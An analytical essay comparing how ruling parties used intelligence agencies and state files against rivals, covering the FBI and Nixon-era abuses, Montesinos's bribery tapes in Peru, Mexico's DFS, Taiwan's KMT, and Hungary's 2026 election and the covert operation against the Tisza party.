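In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been spying on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, which obtained internal documents from the intelligence agencies and questioned their officials. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that Federal Bureau of Investigation headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, that a CIA computer system indexed some 300,000 people, and that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, opened intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973.

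Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's accepted political information from these agencies, and several asked for it. In 1940 Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who had sent him telegrams opposing his defence policy. Harry Truman received reports on unions' negotiating plans, and Dwight Eisenhower's staff learned which senators a civil rights group, the NAACP, was about to lobby. According to the Church Committee's chapter on the White House, *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, many requests were for "name checks", which were searches of existing FBI files. Agents did not verify what they found, so a twenty-year-old allegation could reach a president as if it were new.

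Most of this helped presidents govern more than it helped them win elections. The clearest success involved a sugar bill. In 1961 and 1962 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on people lobbying for a foreign country with an interest in American sugar quotas. The FBI learned how individual members of Congress were leaning, and later judged that the wiretaps had "contributed heavily to the Administration's success" in getting the law it wanted.

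In late October 1964, Lyndon Johnson's aide Bill Moyers also had the FBI run name checks on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent. The FBI reported information on two of them. Johnson won by 23 points, so those reports can't have decided the election.

That summer Johnson had faced an embarrassing dispute at the Democratic convention in Atlantic City. The Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, most of whose members were Black, demanded the seats of the state's all-white official delegation. The FBI sent a special squad, and the White House learned from its bugs and wiretaps which governors the challengers wanted Martin Luther King to recruit, and that they were privately willing to accept a compromise proposed by Congresswoman Edith Green. Party leaders offered two seats, much less than Green had suggested, and the challengers refused. Knowing how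 far the other side will go helps greatly in a negotiation, but the losing side here was a faction of Johnson's own party.

Cartha DeLoach, who led the squad and was the FBI's liaison with the White House, maintained that its purpose was to warn of violence. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Courtney Evans and Cartha DeLoach* he described himself as "an investigator, not a politician". One of his agents remembered a long phone call with a Johnson aide that seemed to be about the president's image. DeLoach told his agents afterwards that the call might have sounded political but wouldn't harm the Bureau.

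### The 1968 election and Anna Chennault

On 31 October 1968, five days before the presidential election, Johnson announced that the United States would stop bombing North Vietnam, hoping to get peace talks going. Progress would probably have helped his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, who was running against Nixon. Johnson suspected that Nixon's campaign was urging South Vietnam to stay away from the talks and wait for a better deal.

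The FBI's *Sullivan Memoranda to John Dean* (1975) records that Johnson's staff asked the FBI on 29 October to tap the South Vietnamese embassy's phones, and that Attorney General Ramsey Clark approved the tap the same day. On 30 October the staff asked the FBI to follow Anna Chennault, a Republican fundraiser with close ties to the South Vietnamese government. Clark later testified that he hadn't known about this. The FBI decided against tapping Chennault's own phone because DeLoach warned that it would be very embarrassing if anyone found out.

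On 2 November the embassy tap picked up Chennault telling the ambassador that her boss had called from New Mexico with the message "Hold on, we are gonna win." South Vietnam's president had announced earlier that day that he would not send a delegation to the talks. Nixon's running mate, Spiro Agnew, was in New Mexico at the time.

Johnson never proved who the boss was. The committee describes the check on Agnew's phone records as part of an investigation in the last two weeks of the campaign, but the FBI's memorandum dates it to 12 November, a week after the vote. The check found no call to Chennault or the embassy, as DeLoach told the president in a call transcribed in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon B. Johnson and Cartha D. “Deke” DeLoach on 13 November 1968*. Its editors add that the agents following Chennault had lost track of her on the crucial day. The government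 was also intercepting the embassy's cables and had bugged the office of South Vietnam's president. Stronger evidence of Nixon's part came decades later from his aide H. R. Haldeman's notes, which record an instruction to "keep Anna Chennault working on" South Vietnam, as The World's *New evidence indicates Nixon himself tried to sabotage Vietnam War peace talks* (2017) reported.

Johnson privately called the contacts treason but never published what he knew. The LBJ Library's *Chennault Affair* (2018) explains that he feared damaging the presidency and having to admit that government agencies had spied on Chennault and an ally. Humphrey lost by only 0.7 points, so publishing the intercepts might have changed the result, though voters might equally have punished the Democrats for the surveillance. The Democrats lost the presidency despite the government's data advantage, which it had used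 lawfully by the standards of the day and for a reason at least partly related to the war.

The intercepts did give Johnson leverage over the winner. Three days after the election he hinted to Nixon that he might expose the affair, and on 11 November Nixon told reporters that Johnson's government could speak for the next administration on foreign policy. Johnson told DeLoach that without the surveillance they would never have got that statement.

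### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, serving eight presidents while the White House changed parties four times. The Church Committee found that he supplied political information to both parties without apparent favouritism, and that this entrenched the Bureau itself. A new president received the same service as his predecessor, even when he came from the other party.

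Officeholders could not always get the FBI's help. In 1968 an aide to Vice-President Humphrey, who was running for president, asked for a special squad at the Democratic convention in Chicago, like the one Johnson had in 1964. Hoover, the bureau's unelected director, refused and told his Chicago office not to "get into anything political".

Hoover's staff ran name checks on every newly elected governor and member of Congress, and kept the results for what they called congressional liaison. The committee did not find that Hoover had blackmailed many politicians, and he may not have needed to, because members of Congress widely believed that he had something on each of them. Hale Boggs, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said in 1971 that the fear of surveillance could compromise public men as effectively as surveillance itself. This fear protected the FBI's budget and independence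 more than it protected any party.

The FBI's attempts to destroy people were cruder. Its counterintelligence programme, COINTELPRO, sent anonymous letters to break up activists' marriages and tried to get people sacked. One internal memorandum called for more interviews with student radicals to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Agents mailed Martin Luther King a recording from bugs in his hotel rooms, with a note that he took as a demand that he kill himself. They also tried to discredit him with churches, universities and the press. King went on leading the movement until his murder in 1968. COINTELPRO became public only after activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and posted its files to newspapers.

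Presidents couldn't rely on what Hoover told them, either. When he met Nixon after the 1968 election, he claimed that Johnson had ordered the FBI to bug Nixon's campaign plane and that DeLoach had done it. The FBI had not bugged the plane, but DeLoach was the main rival for Hoover's job. Hoover's conduct matches that of the disloyal agency in the formal models, except that he was protecting himself from a colleague.

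### Watergate and the tax lists

Nixon's White House had the FBI wiretap seventeen officials and journalists between 1969 and 1971, supposedly to find out who was leaking secrets. At least two of the taps continued after their targets had left the government to advise Senator Edmund Muskie, then the leading Democratic prospect for 1972. From May 1970 the FBI sent its summaries to Haldeman, who handled politics, instead of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. When a tap revealed that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary, was planning an article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, Nixon's staff began preparing a response before he published it.

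In 1970 Nixon approved a plan to open mail illegally, then withdrew his approval five days later after Hoover objected. The next year the White House set up its own unit, the "Plumbers", to stop leaks, and some of its members went on to work for Nixon's re-election committee. On 17 June 1972 police arrested five men, including the re-election committee's security coordinator, with bugging equipment in the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. The burglars had planted bugs there on an earlier visit but learned little of value. Nixon would not have needed them if he could have ordered the FBI to do this work.

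Six days after the break-in arrests, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to drop its investigation, and his recording system captured the conversation. Nobody has proved that he ordered the break-in. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, was passing information about the case to the *Washington Post*. Nixon won the November 1972 election by 23 points, but resigned in August 1974 after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the recordings.

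Nixon's attempt to use tax records against his opponents failed. In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred staff and donors of George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. The House Judiciary Committee later included the attempted misuse of tax information in its articles of impeachment. Less prominent people were easier to hurt. The Church Committee found that the IRS had started tax investigations on political grounds, and that the FBI had obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an audit to keep him away from a Democratic convention.

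Nixon won the 1972 election by 23 points, and nothing in the record suggests that all this gained him anywhere near that much. The best argument for a real effect is that his campaign's sabotage of Muskie during the Democratic primaries may have helped the weaker McGovern win the nomination. But the sabotage relied on forged letters and planted staff, and the taps on Muskie's advisers had ended a year earlier.

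### The laws of the 1970s

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from giving anyone a person's file without that person's written consent, unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. Agencies must publish a notice of each set of personal records they keep. People can ask to see and correct their own files, and can sue over violations. Agencies may not keep records of how people use their rights to speech, assembly and religion unless a statute allows it or the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity.

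That last exception is broad, as is the one for "routine use", which lets an agency share data for any purpose compatible with the original reason for collecting them, as long as it has announced this in advance. The Act binds the agency that holds a file, but courts have ruled that the president's closest staff are not an agency. Congress therefore left the White House free to ask for files but made it riskier for officials to hand them over. In 1976 Congress also made tax returns confidential by statute and limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term.

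Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government must normally persuade a special court that a target is probably a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping somebody in the United States for foreign intelligence. It may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of lawful political activity, and it must limit what it keeps and shares about Americans it overhears. Kennedy's taps on congressional staff and Nixon's taps on Muskie's advisers would have been very hard to justify to such a court. The 1968 embassy tap would have been easy to justify, since an embassy belongs to a foreign power. It would still have picked up Chennault's calls, and FISA would mainly have affected who could read them.

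*Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the committee with helping to make surveillance of citizens, once routine and illegal, exceptional, lawful and subject to oversight. But Thomas Bishop, a former senior FBI official, told the committee that a law against sharing files "wouldn't have made a bit of difference" when the president or the attorney general asked for a file. Walters's refusal in 1972, before any of these laws existed, suggests that much depends on the official, although it is easier to refuse a president when there is a criminal statute to cite. Both laws have been at the centre of American disputes since 2016.

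### Montesinos's price list

In Peru, the evidence came from records kept as part of the corruption. Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990 and put his adviser Vladimiro Montesinos in effective charge of the intelligence service, the SIN. Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, won a second term in 1995 and wanted a third in 2000. The constitution did not allow a third term, but a compliant Congress and elections board found a way round it. Montesinos bribed the people who might have got in the way, made them sign receipts and filmed them taking the money.

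*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these receipts and tapes to calculate what each part of Peru's democracy cost to buy. Its total for judges is partly a guess because the data on them are incomplete.

| Who took the bribe | Usual payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
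| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido give two reasons why about 85 per cent of the money went to television. First, channel owners had more bargaining power than politicians. Fujimori's party won only 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in the 2000 election, so Montesinos needed ten more votes. He paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and another five to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. He could replace anyone who asked for too much, since there were 69 to choose from. But a single television channel that broadcast the truth could do serious damage, so he had to buy every channel with a large audience, and each owner could hold out for more. Second, television viewers know that everybody else has seen the same thing, which makes it much easier for them to act together.

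The prices may partly reflect wealth, as a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't interest a television owner. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the channels were deep in debt. The size of a bribe depends on what the recipient could get by refusing as well as how much the payer needs him, so the prices are a rough guide to which institution mattered most. A general stated television's importance more directly at one of the filmed meetings: "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

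Montesinos tapped the phones of enemies and allies, and 25 screens in his office showed live pictures from places including Congress and the courts. The SIN hid cameras in a brothel and used the films for blackmail. No court would enforce a contract for a bribe, but the tapes of the payments discouraged people from betraying Montesinos because they could expect to be ruined along with him. The tapes also protected him from his employer, since he could have used them to destroy Fujimori.

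The government used other state powers against people who refused its money. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the second-largest channel, later said he had turned down $19 million. In 1997 he let the channel report on torture inside the SIN and on Montesinos's confidential tax returns, which someone had evidently leaked and which showed far more income than his salary. The government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, without which he could not legally own a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders.

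Officially, Fujimori won just under half the vote in the first round in April 2000, and his opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the run-off in May. Fujimori had real support because he had defeated the Shining Path guerrillas and cut inflation from 7,540 per cent to about 10 per cent. No one can tell how many votes the captured channels added. The effect of bribery in Congress is clear, because voters had denied Fujimori a majority and Montesinos bought one for less than a fifth of what he paid a single channel.

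On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape of Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service, paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change parties. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Channel N, a small cable station he had not bribed, showed it repeatedly, and the channels he had bribed soon stopped siding with him. President Alberto Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, less than four months into his third term. More than 1,400 people faced criminal charges, many of them on evidence that Montesinos had collected to keep them loyal.

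### Mexico under the PRI

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 and held elections on schedule throughout. From 1947 the government had a political police force, the Federal Security Directorate (DFS), which reported to the interior ministry. The DFS followed students, union leaders, journalists and opposition politicians, and also members of the PRI. In the 1970s it took part in the torture and disappearance of suspected guerrillas.

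The PRI had many other advantages. It controlled unions, land grants and jobs in state companies, and Emilio Azcárraga, who owned the dominant television network, described himself as a soldier of the party. Two well-known political science accounts attribute its long rule mainly to factors other than the police. Beatriz Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) emphasises voters' fear that their town would lose public money if it elected the opposition. Kenneth Greene's *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) stresses the money the PRI drew from state companies. The number of these companies fell from more than 1,100 in 1982 to just over 200 in 1992, and the party's advantage shrank with them.

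The dates support the view that DFS surveillance was not what kept the PRI in power. The government abolished the DFS in 1985, after a scandal over its links with drug traffickers, and replaced it with new intelligence agencies. The PRI stayed in power for another fifteen years. It came closest to losing in 1988, when the computers counting the votes stopped on election night and its candidate was later declared the winner with about half the vote. The party would not have had to interfere with the count if surveillance had already disabled its rivals. In 1996 a reform removed elections from the interior ministry's control, and in 2000 Vicente Fox of the National Action Party won the presidency by about six points.

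The police still mattered. The DFS worked mostly against people outside the electoral system, and by crushing them it may have narrowed the choice voters had. Nobody can estimate how much a left free to organise in the 1960s and 1970s would have won. But to win contested elections, the PRI depended on money, television and, in the last resort, control of the vote count.

### Taiwan under the Kuomintang

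The Kuomintang (KMT) ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. *Transitional Justice in Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2019) reports that it imprisoned, tortured and executed thousands of people during that period. The KMT held local elections and let independents stand in them, but it banned new opposition parties. Because the police enforced that ban, they played a larger role in elections than the police in Mexico did.

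Surveillance in Taiwan reached well beyond activists. The Taipei Times (2020) reported on 77,000 files, mostly from the provincial police, that an official commission presented that year. Officers kept watching the families of suspected dissidents after the suspects were in prison or dead, and some of the abuses occurred as late as 2000.

In December 1979, after a rally in the city of Kaohsiung ended in violence, the government arrested most of the leading opposition figures, including Lin Yi-hsiung. On 28 February 1980, while he was in custody, somebody stabbed his mother and twin daughters to death at home. Taiwan Insight's *An Unresolved Political Murder in Taiwan* (2026) points out that the police were watching the house closely at the time. The case remains unsolved, but the killings must have frightened anyone thinking of standing against the KMT.

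The crackdown did not stop the opposition for long. Relatives and lawyers of the Kaohsiung defendants won seats in later elections, and in September 1986 activists founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in defiance of the ban on new parties. The police knew from surveillance who the founders were, but President Chiang Ching-kuo decided not to arrest them. By then, arrests would have done too much political damage at home and to relations with the United States, on which Taiwan's security depended. Chiang lifted martial law the following year.

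The KMT then won competitive elections for thirteen more years. Taiwan had grown rich under its rule, the party owned a large business empire, and until 1997 the government, the party and the army controlled all the broadcast television stations. The KMT lost the presidency in 2000 after a split. James Soong, a former KMT politician running as an independent, was ahead in the polls when KMT politicians accused him of putting party money into family accounts. The accusation hurt him. The DPP's Chen Shui-bian, who had defended one of the Kaohsiung prisoners in court, won with 39 per cent, against 37 for Soong and 23 for the KMT's official candidate.

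Police work therefore seems to have mattered most in Taiwan before 1986, when it kept rivals from organising. It looks much less useful afterwards, against a party that already existed and could appear on the ballot.

### Who kept the files

| Country | Who controlled the files | What happened to them | How outsiders learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FBI under Hoover, and the president's staff | The FBI kept its own; Johnson's adviser took the Chennault papers | Burglary, leaks, a Senate inquiry and the courts |
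| Peru | Montesinos personally | Congress holds over 1,600 tapes; many Peruvians think Fujimori took several hundred | A stolen tape on television |
| Mexico | The DFS and the interior ministry | They passed to Fox's government | Fox opened them to the public in 2002 |
| Taiwan | Several security agencies, and possibly the KMT | The agencies' files passed to the DPP government; the KMT denies having any | A commission set up in 2018 |

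No official in these four countries lost office because a rival had obtained the state's files. In Mexico and Taiwan, exposure came after the ruling party had lost an election, and in the United States it mostly came after the officials involved had died or resigned. Peru's government was exposed while still in power, but the tape came from inside the intelligence agency.

Some files also never passed to the next government. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, took the Chennault papers home and in 1973 gave them to Johnson's presidential library in a sealed envelope that was to stay closed for fifty years. The library opened it in 1994. After Hoover died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed the files he had marked as personal, and nobody knows what was in them.

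A new government can also struggle to open the old one's archives. The DPP won Taiwan's presidency in 2000, but the KMT and its allies controlled the legislature until 2016, and the commission began work only in 2018. In 2022 the commission accused the KMT of hiding and deleting files on its informants, while the KMT insisted that it had none (Taipei Times, 2022). More than 4,500 political files were still permanently classified in 2023, when the cabinet approved a plan to open such files after 40 years (Taipei Times, 2023). The National Security Bureau finished handing over its political files only in February 2026. It had reviewed 566,415 items, of which the National Archives classed 51,133 as political (Taipei Times, 2026). The KMT has some reason to complain of bias, because the people who chose what to look for worked for its main rival, but the documents themselves come from agencies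 that served the KMT.

A more serious bias affects which countries have archives to read. If ten ruling parties used secret files against their rivals and it worked for eight, those eight would stay in office and keep their files shut. Historians would read only the other two parties' files and conclude that files don't save governments. The opposite error is also possible, since a party that never needed to spy on anyone leaves no scandal for an inquiry to find. The United States is least affected by this problem, because Congress could force open the files of agencies that were still operating. Even there, the committee saw only what officials had written down and kept, and DeLoach testified that he had once recorded a request from Johnson's office after a White House aide told him not to.

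## Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Hungary's files are coming out much sooner than Mexico's or Taiwan's did, because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, which controlled them, lost power in April 2026. Fidesz had won four elections in a row from 2010, each time with about two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It lost by almost 20 points even though it had a good voter database and sent campaign messages to addresses that people had given the state, and even though intelligence officers had copied the computers of two men who had worked for its main rival.

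### The party's list and the state's lists

Hungarians call Fidesz's database the Kubatov list, after the party's campaign director, Gábor Kubatov. In a recording that came out before the 2010 election, he told activists that he could name the communists in the city of Pécs. Fidesz was in opposition then and collected names by canvassing and petitions, so it first built the list without the state's help.

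Being in government gave Fidesz sources of data that no rival party had. From 2010 the government sent households "national consultations", questionnaires with leading questions, printed at public expense. In 2011 the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, objected that the bar codes on one of them could link people's answers to their names. A new constitution abolished his office at the end of that year, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early.

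Human Rights Watch found in *Trapped in a Web* (2022) that people who had registered for a Covid-19 vaccine, applied for a tax benefit or joined a professional body they were legally required to join later received messages promoting Fidesz's campaign in the 2022 election. This gave Fidesz a data advantage, but it won by about 20 points, so the messages almost certainly didn't decide the election.

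The government used the vaccine addresses again in 2026, according to the *2026 Citizen Election Report*, by the think tank Political Capital and five other Hungarian organisations. The report also describes a cruder use of personal data. Members of Hungary's 13 recognised national minorities can register to vote for their minority's list, but they then lose the right to vote for a party's national list. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union heard of about 150 people, mostly Roma, who had been registered without their knowledge, in some cases after giving their details at a food handout. Many found out at the polling station, when it was too late to change. Nobody has established who organised this. It can't have changed the national result much, because only about 74,000 people were on the minority register, less than 1 per cent of the electorate.

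### "Henry" and Tisza's IT staff

Hungary's intelligence services need only the justice minister's permission to put someone under surveillance for national security reasons. In 2021 the investigative outlet Direkt36 and its partners revealed that journalists, critical businesspeople and opposition politicians had been targeted with Pegasus, spyware the Hungarian state had bought. After the 2022 election the services came under the prime minister's office, led by Antal Rogán, one of Orbán's closest allies.

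Two years later, Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, emerged as the party's most dangerous rival. He took over a tiny party called Tisza, which won 30 per cent of the vote in the European elections of June 2024. That autumn, recordings of his private conversations with a former girlfriend, some of them embarrassing, appeared online.

Direkt36's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* is the main source for what followed. It draws on police documents and hundreds of screenshots that one of the targets saved. This target was 19, used the name Gundalf online and had recently stopped volunteering as an IT specialist for Tisza. On 9 February 2025 a stranger, who later called himself Henry, ordered him to stop supporting the party and promised that if he did, he and his friends would have no trouble.

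By the end of February Henry wanted the opposite, and asked Gundalf to go back to Tisza and work for him in secret. He introduced an assistant who said Henry had been paying him since about September 2024. They planned to get an IT specialist into the party, get him promoted to a senior position and keep a hidden way into the systems in case the party threw him out. At the right moment before the election, they would bring everything down. "Once we have that, we've practically won," Henry wrote.

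Gundalf played along and sent screenshots to an older friend, known as Buddha, who protected Tisza's systems. Some of Henry's boasts were accurate. He knew which restaurant the two had met in, and he sent a picture that Gundalf recognised as the inside of the party's content-management software. On 13 June he announced that his team would publish the names of the members of a Tisza volunteer group, and the names leaked the next day. Tisza had to shut down the Discord server its volunteers used to organise. Henry wrote afterwards that the party's local groups no longer trusted one another, though he had a strong motive to exaggerate.

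### The police case

Gundalf and Buddha decided to expose Henry. By late June they had built a camera into a leather belt, which Gundalf meant to wear to a meeting. On 1 July the belt recorded Gundalf discussing the plan on the phone. The same day, an anonymous informant told a state hotline that the two men were going to film children with a camera hidden in clothing. Few people could have known about the camera, so the informant was probably either close to the two men or watching them.

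The tip had not yet reached the police unit that handles child abuse images when the Constitution Protection Office, Hungary's domestic intelligence agency, phoned police leaders to insist on a quick search. Police normally check such tips before searching. On 8 July they searched Gundalf's home and a boat where Buddha had his office, and took 38 storage devices from the boat alone. At the Office's insistence, technicians from another intelligence service attended and copied the data, which the police usually did themselves.

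The police found no images of children, but they did find Gundalf's screenshots, and some officers wanted to know who Henry was. Their superiors told them to concentrate on the belt, and in December investigators questioned both men as suspects in a case of illegal trade in military technology.

Bigger leaks came in the autumn, while Tisza was choosing its candidates. In October somebody published a list of nearly 20,000 people, and in November the details of about 200,000 users of the party's app. Daily News Hungary's *Assassination-style secret service plot targeted Tisza Party* reports that the government accused Tisza of carelessness and Magyar blamed a Russian-style hacking attack. Henry had talked earlier about wanting to hack the app, but the documents Direkt36 obtained do not show that he did. DW's *Hungary's government accused of spying on opposition* (2026) cites a police officer's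 account that the state was behind the leak. The evidence for Henry's part in the June leak is much stronger, because he announced that leak a day in advance.

### The detective and the government's reply

The officer was Captain Bence Szabó of the police cybercrime division. Direkt36 published its investigation on 24 March 2026, 19 days before the election. Police searched Szabó's office and home that day, and prosecutors questioned him on suspicion of abuse of office. Direkt36 then released a long interview it had filmed with him in February. By 2 April, 2.5 million people had watched it, in a country with about 8 million voters.

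In Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up*, Szabó says the Constitution Protection Office collected the copied data from his unit without any paperwork. He and several colleagues documented the Henry affair unofficially, in what he called a shadow investigation. He was sure an intelligence unit was behind Henry, because few organisations in Hungary could follow people and get into their computers like that, but he said he had no direct evidence of which one.

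The government did not deny its services' involvement, but said they were countering Ukrainian espionage. Máté Kocsis, Fidesz's parliamentary leader, called the affair "an unprecedented Ukrainian secret service operation", as The European Conservative's *Exposed! Hungarian Tisza Party’s Ukrainian-Linked IT Specialists* reported. The government posted a video on its Facebook page of the Office questioning the 19-year-old. According to DW, officials offered no evidence for calling one of the two men a Ukrainian spy, and there was also no evidence that Orbán had personally ordered the operation.

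Átlátszó, another investigative outlet, doubts both versions. Sources in its *Hacker convicted of hacking and blackmail involving explicit images*, published after the election, say that Henry was very unlikely to have been one of the Office's professional staff and may have belonged to a well-paid private unit that had worked against opposition parties for years. The Office also had its own reasons to be interested in Buddha. A court convicted him in 2014 of blackmailing someone with stolen intimate pictures, and in 2019 he asked lawyers about selling products in Hungary that count as intelligence equipment.

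These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A private team could have worked against Tisza while the Office steered the police away from that team, and an agency with a legitimate reason to watch one man can still pass what it finds to a party. The best-documented facts are that the Office pressed for the searches and that, nine months before an election, intelligence technicians copied the devices of the man who protected the opposition's systems. No outsider has shown what the agencies did with the copies or whether Fidesz received any of the data, as it would have to for this to count as a data advantage.

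### What inquiries have found since the election

Five days after the vote, Reuters' *Hungary’s Magyar says documents from outgoing government being destroyed* (2026) reported Magyar's claim that officials were destroying sensitive documents. He became prime minister in May. Prosecutors had already opened an inquiry into abuse of office on 9 April, while Orbán was still in power. On 4 November they transferred part of the case to the National Bureau of Investigation, the police body whose leaders had kept Szabó's unit away from Henry. The bureau's investigation now covers suspected espionage by a criminal group, abuse of office and unlawful covert surveillance, according to ma.hu's *Kémkedés gyanúja miatt is nyomoznak a Gundalf-ügyben* (2026).

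The new government has also reviewed the intelligence services internally. Budai (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Leváltották az Alkotmányvédelmi Hivatal műveleti igazgatóit*, that the government had replaced the Constitution Protection Office's operational directors and that the review may have led to more than a hundred criminal complaints. Two days later Magyar announced that the Office had regularly worked against Tisza on political orders, and had watched him, his relatives and the organisers of the party's demonstrations. RTL's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reports the claim and Fidesz's answer that it broke no law. According to ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026), the review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences, and journalists and influencers may be among the people under surveillance.

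Magyar's summary of the secret report calls for the same caution as the KMT's complaints about Taiwan's commission, because it concerns his political opponents. He hopes to publish part of the report after parliament's national security committee discusses it. Court cases would be better evidence because Fidesz officials could challenge the documents.

### The result

Turnout on 12 April 2026 was 79.56 per cent, a record.

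| Party | Share of domestic list vote | Share of all list votes | Seats (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 55.8% | 53.2% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 36.3% | 38.6% | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.9% | 5.6% | 6 |

The second column adds postal ballots from citizens who have no address in Hungary, most of whom support Fidesz. Orbán conceded.

The turnout makes widespread fear of voting unlikely. It is weaker evidence about fear of organising, because the leaks exposed volunteers and app users, who were a few per cent of the electorate, and some of them may have become less politically active without affecting turnout.

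### Why Fidesz lost

Fidesz had the vaccine addresses in both 2022 and 2026. Counting all list votes, it won the first election by about 20 points and lost the second by about 15, so its margin fell by some 34 points. Other factors had a much larger effect on voters than the data did.

The *Citizen Election Report* treats the economy as a main cause of Fidesz's defeat. Most voters had felt their living standards falling since autumn 2022, and from 2023 Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union, while hospitals, schools and railways got worse. Corruption added to the discontent, because Magyar could tell voters that the money had gone to the government's friends. But Fidesz had survived discontent before by blaming Brussels, migrants or the war, and by persuading even unhappy voters that nobody else could govern.

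A Political Capital study of the campaign cites Medián polling from June 2025 in which 53 per cent thought Péter Magyar, the leader of Tisza, was competent to be prime minister, and 44 per cent thought Orbán was. More people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Most of the smaller opposition parties then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote, which left only five national lists, the fewest since 1990. A discontented majority was a much greater threat to Fidesz when it had one party to vote for than when it was spread over six.

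These polls came before two of the other popular explanations could have had any effect. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising in the EU after September 2025. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz, government agencies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on the two platforms, 87 per cent of all political advertising spending there. Without advertising, Fidesz's politicians posted two to three times as much as Tisza's but got about half the interactions. Political Capital concludes that the ban made the online contest considerably fairer, which seems right, but it probably moved few votes. In persuasion experiments, political advertising had an effect of less than one percentage point. Even if the ban had moved the margin three points against Fidesz, Tisza would have won comfortably without it.

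Fidesz had more trouble persuading voters than reaching them. The party said that a Tisza government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, and its Budapest branch and central page posted an AI-generated video in which a girl waits for her father and soldiers then execute him. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026. In Political Capital's own survey, 78 per cent of government supporters believed that Ukraine and its Western allies were trying to pull Hungary in, but 62 per cent of the public as a whole rejected the idea. A party can use a list of e-mail addresses to send such a message to more people without convincing them.

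The spying became public late in the campaign, when Tisza was already well ahead in the polls, so the scandal can't explain the government's defeat. It may have strengthened opposition to the government, and it probably made further operations riskier in the final weeks, but nobody has measured how many votes it changed.

Magyar's habit of warning people in advance may have mattered more. He used his knowledge of Fidesz's methods to predict smears. When rumours spread of a sex video involving two leading Tisza figures, parts of the pro-government media seem to have held back from using it. Political Capital compares this to vaccination and cites psychological experiments in which people who had seen a weak version of a false argument were better at resisting it later. For Hungary, it interprets events and does not measure the effect, but its interpretation is consistent with the models of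 blackmail, in which leaks lose their effect once the public knows where they come from.

The last explanation is that Fidesz misjudged public opinion. Political Capital argues that friendly pollsters reassured the leadership when they should have warned it, so Fidesz came to believe its own claims about a weak opposition and a certain victory. This is close to the dictator's information problem, except that flattery from pollsters seems to have misled Fidesz more than fear among voters did. It also shows that spying on a rival does little to help a party understand the public. If Henry worked for people close to the government, they could see who had lunch with whom in Tisza's IT team, yet Fidesz's leaders misjudged millions of voters.

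Better polling might not have helped Fidesz win back voters, but it might have led the party to change the electoral system. Hungary's system gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45 per cent of the list vote, and in 2026 Tisza won 71 per cent of the seats with 53.2 per cent of the vote. If Fidesz had known it was far behind, it would have had a strong reason to make the system more proportional, and it still had the majority to do so.

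### If the lead had been smaller

The election shows that Fidesz's advantages were smaller than the lead voters wanted to give Tisza, but not how large they were. If state media, public money, data and everything else together moved the margin ten points toward Fidesz, voters choosing freely would have given Tisza a lead of about 25 points, and a challenger whom voters preferred by 8 points would have lost. The published result is just as consistent with advantages worth only two points.

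Postal votes alone cut Tisza's lead from 19.5 points to about 15. In a close race the same ballots would have been worth roughly four points, so a party leading by four points among voters in Hungary would only have tied the national list vote, which fills 93 seats. Voters in Hungary decide the other 106 seats in single-member constituencies, whose boundaries Fidesz redrew in 2024 without consulting anyone. The state doesn't remove dead people from the postal register, and anyone may hand in another person's postal ballot.

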